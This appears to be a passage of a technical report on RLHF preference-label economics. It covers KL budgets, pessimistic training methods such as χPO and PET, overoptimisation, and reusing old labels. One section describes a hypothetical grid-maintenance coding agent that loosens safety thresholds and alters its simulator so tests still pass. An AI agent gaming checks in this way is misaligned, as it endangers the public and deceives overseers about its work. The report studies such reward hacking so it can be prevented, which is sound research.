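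The ceilings are optimistic. Even with a perfect ranking of the 200 candidates, the best would average 2.75σ above the mean, less than the 3.26σ in the table.

Suppose a lab has 10,000 labels and has set K at 5.3 nats. The ceiling stays at 3.26σ if the lab buys 90,000 more labels without changing K, or if it raises K to 7.6 nats without buying labels. The ceiling rises to 3.90σ only if the lab does both. Within this model, labels and KL budget are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the lab has more of the other.

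In practice the extra labels would still be of some use at a fixed K, because they also make the reward model more accurate on familiar answers. Suppose the reward model's score equals gold reward plus independent normal noise with the same variance as gold reward. Optimising by K nats then raises gold reward by 0.71σ√(2K), compared with σ√(2K) without noise, where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward. If more labels halve the noise variance, the gain at the same K rises by about 15%.

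Increasing K without new labels can make results worse. In the theory, a larger K never does harm, because the reward model gives every unlabelled answer the average score μ. But real reward models overrate some unfamiliar answers, so a larger K can cause overoptimisation. Methods that lower uncertain scores try to bring practice closer to the theory.

A lab that increases its labels from M₁ to M₂ can turn the law into a rule for adjusting K:

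new K = old K + log(M₂/M₁)

This rule doesn't require a value for p, as long as 2pM is well above 1. Doubling the number of labels adds 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.3. For best-of-N, the rule means increasing N in proportion to the number of labels. 5.3 nats corresponds to about 545 candidates, and 7.6 nats to about 5,440.

The rule comes from the ceiling, so it is the upper end of what theory supports. In the all-pairs procedure, the useful K grows only half as fast, by about 1.15 nats for every tenfold increase in labels. The two formulas differ even more in the value of K itself. With 100,000 labels and p = 0.01, one gives 7.6 nats and the other 1.5. A lab should therefore find a good K by experiment at one dataset size and use the rule only to adjust K for other sizes.

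### The experimental test

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a much larger simulated labeller than the one Gao and colleagues had used. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, supplied the gold rewards. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on its labels.

The team took 1,000 prompts from the Arena 140K dataset, which covers coding, mathematics, creative writing and other topics. They sampled 600 answers per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter policy and split them into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full 300,000. To test each model, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. Each dataset's peak was the highest average gold reward at any N.

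They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers using the closed-form solution for KL-penalised training. For the noisy runs, they drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. About two-thirds of the noisy labels were therefore right, somewhat below the 75% implied by human raters agreeing with each other 63% of the time.

For each setting, they fitted a straight line to the peak gains of ten reward models, first against √log M and then against other functions of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each fit accounts for, in five of the ten settings.

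| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M. For the smallest reward model with noisy labels, log M fits very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With noiseless labels, √log M fits significantly better for both larger models. Aouad and colleagues did not report a run with noisy labels for the largest model.

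The choice between the two formulas matters little to a lab buying labels. Suppose the lab has gone from 600 labels to 300,000 and is considering 3 million. The √log M formula predicts that the extra 2.7 million labels would add 30% of the improvement so far, and the log M formula predicts 37%.

The experiment gives less support to the theory's explanation of why gains grow this way. In the theory, rewards are independent, so a label on one pair gives no information about any other. If a lab labelled only separate pairs, as the team did, it would learn which answer won each pair but not how the winners rank against one another. Its gain could then never exceed 0.56σ, the average advantage of the better of two answers, however many labels it bought. But the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 labels, because the reward models learned features that apply across answers and prompts.

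The number of prompts also grew with the number of labels, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the fits can't separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied prompts. The variety probably matters. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems, and found that for a training set of a given size, more problems with fewer solutions each worked better than the reverse. A lab that buys one label on each of 100,000 prompts may therefore do better than the fitted curve suggests.

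The rule for adjusting K assumes that the K at which the peak occurs grows with log M. The published fits don't test this assumption because they cover only the height of the peak.

### Finding the peak in practice

Aouad and colleagues could locate each peak because they had the gold reward for every test answer. A lab has to pay for that information. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that sets N, or an equivalent parameter, from a one-time sample of true rewards.

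A simpler check is to have people compare answers from two policies trained to different values of K. Measuring a win rate to within three percentage points takes about 1,070 comparisons, or about $1,400 at $1.30 each. For a lab with 100,000 labels, a few such checks cost far less than the next batch of training data. They are also the only direct evidence the lab can get about whether its current K is too high.

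### From the law to real training

Unlike best-of-N and tilting, reinforcement learning updates the policy's weights, and it uses KL divergence much less efficiently. Gao and colleagues found that it needed far more divergence than best-of-N both to improve gold reward and to overoptimise, although it reached a higher peak. Part of the divergence comes from changes unrelated to reward. The amount also depends on the algorithm. Hou and colleagues found that GRPO moved the policy significantly further from its starting point than PPO did, yet the resulting models performed about equally well. The table's budget of 7.6 nats therefore can't be applied directly to a PPO run. The lab has to find the right level for its own algorithm, and it is untested whether K should still grow with log M under reinforcement learning.

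How the lab enforces K may also matter. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that the size of the penalty did not change the gold reward reached at a given divergence. They warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Lambert, by contrast, holds that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence but requires more training steps.

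Policy training also brings smaller gains than selection does. Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters and found that PPO improved scores on reasoning tests considerably less than best-of-N selection did. In one of the better PPO runs, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 53.6. The reward-model score rose throughout training, but scores on mathematics and coding levelled off early.

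The law's dependence on √K also holds only if extreme rewards are rare. Aouad and colleagues examined gold rewards for four prompts, and none followed a normal distribution exactly. All four had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, which would make large gains harder to reach than the formula implies.

Extreme errors in the reward model would be more dangerous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless answer once in 10,000 times and the reward model scores it at 1,000. A policy that gives this answer once in 100 times scores about 10 points higher on average, and its divergence is only 0.04 nats, which any practical KL budget would allow.

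Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. When they searched for text that one of the models overrated, they found that a policy using the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy but raise its average score by less than 0.03. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving quality. Gold reward does fall in experiments, so at least one of these conditions must not hold there. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to systematic errors that reward models make on unfamiliar answers, such as a learned preference for length that no longer tracks quality once answers become very long.

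Nobody has tested the law with human labels. A model that supplies gold rewards applies one consistent standard, which may be easier for another model to learn than the judgements of many different people. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, using people's votes as labels. With more data, the models became steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones also improved on questions with a correct answer, but results on tests of subjective preference showed no trend. This may be partly because raters in some of those tests favoured particular styles, such as longer answers, while the models became less influenced by style as training data grew. The study used forum votes rather than labels on a lab's own prompts, and it measured prediction error rather than the quality of a trained policy. Still, labs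 need preference labels most for subjective judgements, where the returns to more data could be even lower than the logarithmic law predicts.

The proofs also assume that the lab picks its pairs without knowing their rewards. Interactive labelling breaks this assumption because earlier labels affect the policy that writes the next answers. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

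## Choosing a conservative training method and knowing its limits

A KL budget limits how far training moves the policy overall, but it treats an answer with four labels the same as one with hundreds. Pessimism accounts for the difference by optimising a deliberately low estimate of reward, which is lower for answers with fewer labels. Exact pessimism takes too much compute for a language model, so labs approximate it with methods that need less.

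### How a rarely labelled answer wins by luck

In the earlier example of three answers about autumn leaves, A is bare, B is clear, and C cites an invented study. The lab samples 200 answers from the reference policy and gets 120 copies of A, 76 of B and 4 of C. Labellers compare each one with a standard answer that is exactly as good as A. A and C both have a true quality of 0, so each should win half the time. B has a true quality of 1 and should win 73% of the time.

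With only four comparisons, C has a 31% chance of winning at least three. The results might then look like this:

| Answer | Comparisons | Wins | Observed win rate | Lower bound | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60 | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| B | 76 | 55 | 72% | 58% | 73% |
| C | 4 | 3 | 75% | 14% | 50% |

Plain maximisation picks C, which costs the lab 23 points of true win rate. A pessimistic lab ranks the answers by a lower confidence bound instead:

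lower bound = observed win rate − √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of comparisons, and δ is the risk the lab accepts that the true rate lies below the bound (5% in the table). The margin is 14 points for B and 61 for C, so the lab picks B, and would do so even if C had won all four of its comparisons. C would overtake B if it kept winning 75% of the time over about 55 comparisons.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short proof that this rule works in general. Write R for an answer's true reward, R⁻ for its lower bound, a* for the best answer and â for the answer with the highest lower bound. If the bounds hold, then R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a*), and therefore

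R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*)

The lab loses at most the amount by which it underestimated the best answer. In the example, that is 15 points, no matter how little the lab knows about C.

The margin protects only against random error in the labels. If labellers overlook the invented study and prefer C every time, more labels will raise C's lower bound until pessimistic training favours C too.

A language model has too many possible answers for the lab to count wins for each, so the lab would have to compute the margin from the reward model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that this often means solving a hard optimisation problem at every step. Solving it is usually infeasible outside simple settings, such as rewards that are linear in known features.

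### One good policy or all policies

Plain maximisation can select any answer that the lab overrates. Its guarantee therefore requires the labels to represent every policy that training might produce (all-policy coverage). Pessimism requires only that they represent one good policy (single-policy coverage).

Pessimism can need far fewer labels than plain maximisation. For a policy that always gives the same answer, the coverage number is one divided by the answer's reference probability, which is 2.6 for B and 50 for C. In the bounds that Jiang and Xie present, the shortfall in reward grows with √(coverage number / n). The bound for plain maximisation has to use the worst coverage number, 50, while the pessimistic bound can use B's 2.6, so plain maximisation needs about 19 times as many labels for the same guarantee. If the labels don't cover the best policy at all, the pessimistic guarantee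 still holds relative to the best policy they do cover.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that this gap exists in RLHF, assuming that reward is a linear function of d known features of an answer. With pessimism and adequate coverage, the shortfall shrinks roughly as √(d/n), but without pessimism, for every dataset size there are problems on which the policy falls short by at least 0.1 on average.

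Buying more labels does not remove the danger, because a rarer answer can take C's place. An answer that the reference policy gives once in 50 times gets only four labels in a sample of 200 answers, and one that it gives once in 5,000 times still gets only four in a sample of 20,000.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty, β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for each answer, adds little overhead because the reference model only has to calculate the probability of each sampled answer, which takes much less compute than generating one.

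The penalty's weakness is that a logarithm grows slowly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to exp(R/β) times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 times.

This can take probability away from well-labelled answers. In the earlier calculation with β = 0.5, the faulty score for C made both A and B less likely than before training, although nearly all the labels concerned them. Huang and colleagues connect this effect to a known problem with DPO, which often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers.

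Early stopping keeps the policy as it was before quality started to fall. It saves training compute, but the lab needs people or an AI judge to measure quality during training. When Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, DPO peaked about halfway through its first pass over the labels and then got worse. A lab training for the usual full pass would have missed that peak. Early stopping also applies one limit to every prompt, even where the labels would support further training.

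### Chi-squared regularisation

The chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in probability much more heavily:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

A policy that always answers C has about four times the KL divergence of one that always answers B (3.9 nats versus 0.97) and about 30 times the chi-squared divergence (24.5 versus 0.82).

There is a statistical reason to prefer the steeper penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that if the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers is ε, its average error on another policy's answers is at most about ε · √(1 + χ²). A chi-squared penalty is therefore a form of pessimism, because it is larger for policies whose scores could be less reliable. No such bound holds for KL divergence.

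Their method, χPO, uses both penalties with the same weight β. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, which the method needs in order to rearrange the solution into a loss on the policy, as DPO does. The result is the DPO loss with one function replaced:

loss = −log σ(β · φ(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β · φ(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

where φ(z) = z + log z. DPO uses log z alone. χPO also caps the difference between the two terms. It needs the same four probabilities as DPO, so it costs practically nothing extra. An answer can now become at most 1 + R/β times as likely as before, which is 11 times for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

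The table compares the best policies under each penalty in the autumn example, with C's faulty score of 3.

| β | Probability of C, KL only | True quality, KL only | Probability of C, both penalties | True quality, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

With the KL and chi-squared penalties combined, true quality reaches 0.74, higher than KL alone achieves at any β, because they suppress C much more than they suppress B. But chi-squared regularisation only delays overoptimisation, and C still dominates as β approaches zero.

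The experiments are consistent with this. On the summarisation task, with GPT-4o as the judge, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline at the usual settings (β = 0.05 and one pass over the data). DPO won 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β reduced to 0.005 and one pass, χPO won 50.6% and DPO 14.7%.

χPO is therefore mostly insurance against a β that is too low or training that lasts too long. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, reimplemented it and found little advantage at standard settings. It scored 39.2% to DPO's 38.8% on summaries, and 92.8 to DPO's 95.0 on a task of writing positive film reviews.

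The lab still has to choose β, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best value from the data. A lab that doesn't know the best value can set β in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, and get a weaker guarantee. With four times as many labels, it could halve β. The guarantee also assumes that every answer has a single underlying score, but group preferences can be circular: most people may prefer A to B, most B to C, and most C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences have no underlying score, no method can guarantee a good result from single-policy coverage alone.

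### Making the reward model pessimistic

A lab can also leave the policy training alone and lower the uncertain scores themselves. The older way to do this is with an ensemble: the lab fits several reward models to the same labels from different random starting points, then scores each answer by

lowest of r₁(y), …, r_k(y), or average − λ · variance

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The models in an ensemble should agree about B, which has many labels, and disagree about C. If training an 8-billion-parameter reward model costs about as much as running DPO on a model that size, training five on 100,000 labels costs around $150, far less than the labels themselves. Using all five to score every sampled answer later costs more than training them.

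Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models often shared errors. If labellers overlooked the invented study, all five models will overrate C.

Xu and colleagues train a single reward model to be pessimistic. Starting from an ordinary reward model, their method, PET, adjusts it to minimise

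(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + λ · (loss on the labels)

The term in brackets lowers the scores of the answers the reward model currently rates highest. The loss on the labels counteracts this where people preferred those answers. Few labels involve C, so lowering its score barely affects the loss, but lowering B's score would contradict dozens of labels. The method needs no new labels, but it needs many sampled answers. Xu and colleagues used 64 per prompt and would have used more with more compute.

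They then ran PPO with and without a KL penalty and had a 32-billion-parameter model compare the results with summaries written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary. The results also show that a policy can move far from the reference policy without getting worse. But on this task the policy moved 12 times as far as the ordinary one for a gain of 0.6 points, which is too small to matter. Combining the two safeguards gave a worse result than using either alone.

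The gain was larger on film reviews, where PPO scored 98.3 with the pessimistic reward model and 91.8 with the ordinary one and a KL penalty. All of these models had 1 billion parameters. Based on this evidence, a lab whose KL penalty already works has little reason to switch to PET, though PET may help a lab that needs to move its policy far from the reference policy.

### Why ordinary reward estimates can be enough

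Many labs rely on the KL penalty and use the reward model's scores without correcting for uncertainty. Wu and colleagues call this approach greedy sampling because it lacks that correction, and they prove that it works, even though the result from Zhu and colleagues seems to rule it out.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write η for 1/β. Wu and colleagues show that the trained policy comes within ε of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labels is at least

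6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

where C measures how well the labelled answers cover the reference policy, and N is the number of reward functions under consideration.

The two results are compatible because they concern different problems. Zhu and colleagues don't limit how far the policy can move from the reference policy, so it can put all its probability on an answer that has almost no labels. Under the KL penalty, no answer can become more than e^η times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Labels that cover the reference policy therefore also cover, to some degree, every policy that training could produce.

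Wu and colleagues also measure the shortfall from a different target, the best policy under the penalised objective, which can be far from the best policy overall. In the autumn example with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the best policy under that objective answers B only 62% of the time, so average quality is 0.62. By the measure in their theorem, this policy has no shortfall, although always answering B would score 1.

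For the model to give B 95% of the time, the lab would have to lower β to about 0.29, which would make the number of labels in the formula about 450 times as large. At β = 0.01, an answer can become up to e^100 times as likely, which is no limit in practice. The formula gives a sufficient number of labels, and a lab may manage with far fewer, but the theorem offers little reassurance if the penalty is weak.

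The penalty does have one statistical benefit. Near the optimum of the penalised objective, an error in the estimated rewards causes a shortfall proportional to the square of the error. Halving the shortfall therefore takes twice as many labels, instead of the usual four times as many without the penalty.

In simulations that Wu and colleagues also ran, greedy sampling did almost as well as methods that reward uncertain answers. The simulations had only six possible answers, used η = 1 and collected new labels throughout, so they don't test a large model trained on a fixed dataset.

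### What conservative training gives up

Suppose a fourth answer, D, explains the colours with an excellent analogy and has a true quality of 2. The reference policy gives it once in 10,000 answers, so a sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it. Without a label on D or anything like it, no training method can tell that D is better than B. A pessimistic method will mark D down because its score is uncertain.

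Jiang and Xie contrast pessimism, which keeps the policy within the current data, with optimism, which favours uncertain answers to learn about them. Optimism makes sense only if the lab can buy labels on the answers it tries.

D does not always need its own label, because reward models generalise. In a linear model, for instance, the labels only have to cover the features that a good policy uses. If labellers often preferred analogies on other prompts, the reward model may score D correctly. Conservative training fails to find a good answer when none of the labels cover what makes it good.

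The loss from conservative training is the quality the lab could reach with labels on the right answers minus the quality it reaches without them. When A, B and C are the only possible answers, the loss is 0.49 with the best KL penalty and 0.26 with χPO. When D is also possible, the losses rise to 1.49 and 1.26. A better penalty recovers nearly half of the loss on answers the labels cover, but none of the loss from missing D.

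This loss does not show up in reward-model scores or in win rates against the lab's earlier policies. A lab can look for it by having people compare its policy's answers with answers from experts or a different model. If the outside answers often win and the reward model fails to predict this, the labels don't capture something that people prefer in those answers.

### When errors cost more than missed gains

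In these examples a bad answer is about as harmful as a missed improvement. When a model acts in the world, an error can be far more harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that understands its environment well and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. A reward model fitted to human comparisons can supply such a reward.

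In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger comes from the agent's skill, since an incompetent agent could not have made them. The lab can fix any one loophole after finding it, but there are too many to list in advance.

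Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about people's true preferences the reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D grows as an arbitrary goal's results fall further below the safety threshold. For example, D is 2.3 bits if the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01. A preference label carries at most one bit, so if p is one in a million, the lab needs at least 2.3 million labels, which cost $3 million at $1.30 each. If p is one in a billion, the labels cost at least $3 billion.

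The smaller requirement is not far above the 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2, but the larger one is too large to collect. Nobody has measured p for a real system. Marklund and colleagues suggest that 1/p could be in the millions or billions, and that D could also be enormous. But their main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax this only by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value. Real reward models generalise more widely, which could greatly reduce the requirement.

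They propose limiting how hard the agent optimises, which they say is usually done with KL penalties or early stopping. They prove that even a little information about preferences can make an agent better than an uninformed policy if the penalty has the right strength, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The theorem does not specify that strength. It also measures distance from a policy too ignorant to do much harm, whereas a lab's reference policy is already a capable model, so staying close to it is only as safe as that model.

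A simple calculation shows when caution is worth the lost quality. Suppose a looser penalty raises average quality by 0.3 per answer but adds a probability p_h of harm H, measured in the same units. Loosening the penalty is worthwhile only if p_h is below 0.3/H. If H is 1, the lab can accept a risk of up to 30%. If H is 1,000, the limit is 3 in 10,000, and the lab would need about 10,000 test answers, all harmless, to be 95% confident of meeting it. At $1.30 per check, that costs $13,000. If H is 10 million, the same test takes 100 million answers and costs $130 million, and it would still miss harms that occur only outside the test conditions.

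The choice of penalty matters more when H is large. Suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives that action the top score. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty allows the trained policy to take the action up to 2% of the time. The combined penalty of χPO limits it to 11 times in a million.

Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to systems that labs train with early stopping and then deploy with fixed weights, as they do with most current models. For a chat assistant whose users can recognise and ignore a bad answer, H is small, and the improvement that conservative training gives up probably matters more than the harm it prevents. For an agent that controls a power grid, the lab should give up that improvement unless it can show that the risk is low enough.

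## Reusing old labels

Conservative training cannot find good answers that no label covers. Labels from earlier projects or model versions may cover some of them, and the lab has already paid for these labels. But old labels lose value for three reasons, each of which has its own check. The current model may no longer give answers like those in the dataset, the lab may have changed its instructions to labellers, or the model may have already learned the differences that the labels record.

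### Answers the current model no longer gives

The most direct check is to sample pairs of answers from the current policy, have people label them, and count how often a reward model trained on the old labels scores the human-preferred answer higher. Labeling 400 pairs at $1.30 each costs $520 and gives this accuracy to within about five percentage points. The lab then compares it with the model's accuracy on old pairs held out of training.

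A reward model's agreement with annotators can drop sharply on labels newer than its training data. In Meta's social chat project, annotators labelled some answers while chatting with the model live. Nie and colleagues fitted a reward model to labels up to September 2024. It agreed with 61% of the live choices in September's batch but only 50 to 51% in the next three, which is no better than chance.

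Low accuracy may mean that the old labels are out of date, or that two answers from a well-trained policy are so close in quality that any reward model would struggle to separate them. A lab can check which by adding new labels to the training data and testing again on other new pairs, although a few hundred labels may be too few to change the reward model. At Meta, adding the December batch raised accuracy on that batch's live choices from 55% to 67%, so the earlier labels had lacked information that a reward model could learn.

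Noise in the test labels can also hide a difference. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair. Training improved a reward model by one point when measured against single labels, but by four points on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Unanimous test sets are expensive, however. If any two raters agree 63% of the time, a lab has to collect three labels on each of about 900 pairs to get 400 unanimous ones, which costs about $3,500. Single labels are enough to detect a large drop.

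The prompts should be recent too. In a live test, Meta compared training the same model on prompts from the latest version's traffic with training it on prompts from earlier versions. The recent prompts raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% relative to the older ones.

### Instructions that have changed

A lab can check whether its standards have changed by having two people relabel a sample of old pairs under the current instructions. If the standards are the same, an old label should match a new one about as often as the two new labels match each other. Relabeling 360 pairs this way costs about $940 and can reveal a difference of about six percentage points between the two agreement rates. If the new raters agreed with each other 63% of the time but with the old labels only 55% of the time, the lab would have good reason to suspect a change.

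The lab should run this check separately for different kinds of prompts. For instance, a new rule about citing sources may reverse many labels on factual questions but leave comparisons of poems unchanged.

Nie and colleagues credit Meta's nearly constant guidelines for the lack of conflict between batches. Accuracy on September's static chat pairs rose from 72.5% to 74.2% after they added three later batches to the training data.

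### Differences the model has already learned

In DPO, each label's effect on the policy shrinks as the policy learns that label. The effect is proportional to σ(−g), where g is the gap between the policy's implicit scores for the two answers, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. This factor is 0.5 when g is 0, 0.12 when g is 2 and 0.018 when g is 4, so a pair with a gap of 4 has about 1/28 the effect of a pair with no gap. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes selecting the pairs with small gaps. Calculating the gap takes no new labels, but the lab has to measure it against an older reference policy, because every gap is zero when the current model is its own reference.

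A small gap can also mean that the two answers are about equally good and the label is close to random. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) grouped answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated answers, by the difference in their ratings. Pairs with similar ratings slowed training and gave worse results than pairs with clear differences. A lab can safely drop pairs with very large implicit gaps, but pairs with small gaps are not necessarily valuable.

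Old preference pairs can be worth keeping even if both answers came from weaker models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), imitating the chosen answers improved a model only if a stronger model had written them. DPO helped even when the chosen answers came from models no stronger than the one being trained. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found the same on reasoning problems. Imitating a 7-billion-parameter model's answers made the trained model worse, but using DPO to prefer those answers over a 3-billion-parameter model's improved it about as much as DPO on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

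*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports an exception, in which pairs from two models trained to use search lowered a stronger model's score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, by 1.3 points. The suggested reason is that the two weaker models had adapted to different training conditions, so the difference between their answers was not a useful guide to quality. A short training run on a sample of the old pairs would reveal such a problem with little compute.

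### Keeping, pooling or sampling old batches

A lab that collects preference labels in rounds has to decide in each round what to do with the earlier batches. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the options over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the annotators and supplied the gold reward. The team fitted a new reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

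One study compared three ways to assemble the reward model's training data: using only the latest batch, pooling all batches, or sampling from every batch while keeping the total size constant. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from the reference policy, and it was already ahead in the second round. Sampling was slightly better than using the latest batch. All three did better than a single round of training, which gave negative gold reward beyond about 200 nats.

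Pooling worked best mainly because it used more labels. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others. Sampling also mixed labels from every round, but it gained little without the extra labels. The added training cost is small. Over four rounds, pooling 1,000 labels per round requires training reward models on 10,000 examples instead of 4,000. Even for an 8-billion-parameter model at $0.0003 per example, that adds about $2 for each pass over the data, while the 4,000 labels cost $5,200.

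The result somewhat favours pooling because the simulated annotator's standards never changed. Wolf and colleagues also did not test 4,000 labels collected entirely on the latest policy's answers. Their experiment therefore shows that adding old labels to new ones is better than discarding them, but not that an old label is as useful as a new one.

Combining reward models was less effective than pooling the data. The team tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. None of these matched pooling with 70 million parameters. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest came close by the fourth round, but both require running every reward model on every answer.

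Restarting each round from the original reference policy was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs. A lab should therefore keep its old labels even when it discards the policy it trained on them.

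Gains levelled off after about three rounds, probably in part because each batch added proportionally less to the pooled data. The second batch doubled the pool, but the fourth enlarged it by only a third. The remaining errors were also smaller, which left less to correct.

Some overoptimisation remained under every option. In each round, the reward model's scores diverged from the gold scores again once the policy had moved far from the labelled answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge only if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's answers. PPO does not ensure this.

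### Reweighting old labels

A lab can also try to correct the mismatch between old answers and current ones without buying labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each label's loss by

w = [π_now(chosen) · π_now(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) · π_old(rejected)]

where π_old is the policy that wrote the answers and π_now is the current one. Pairs that the current policy is likelier to produce count for more. This helps when a reward model is too simple to fit every comparison and has to compromise, because the weights make it more accurate on current answers at the expense of old ones.

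In the autumn example, suppose the labels come from the reference policy and the current policy is the one trained with β = 1. A label comparing A with B gets a weight of 0.66 and one comparing B with C gets 13.2, so one B–C label counts as much as 20 A–B labels.

The result then depends heavily on a few labels. The effective number of labels is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, 100 labels on pairs of different answers count as only 23, and as only 5 for the policy trained with β = 0.5. If C won its few comparisons by luck, reweighting makes the mistake worse. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove reflects this problem, since it grows in proportion to the largest weight.

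In practice, the reward model was retrained after every 100,000 training samples, and then policy training continued. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and judged the results against reference answers. The table compares standard reinforcement learning with three stages of the method.

| Task | Policy | Standard win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
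| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Short chat answers | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

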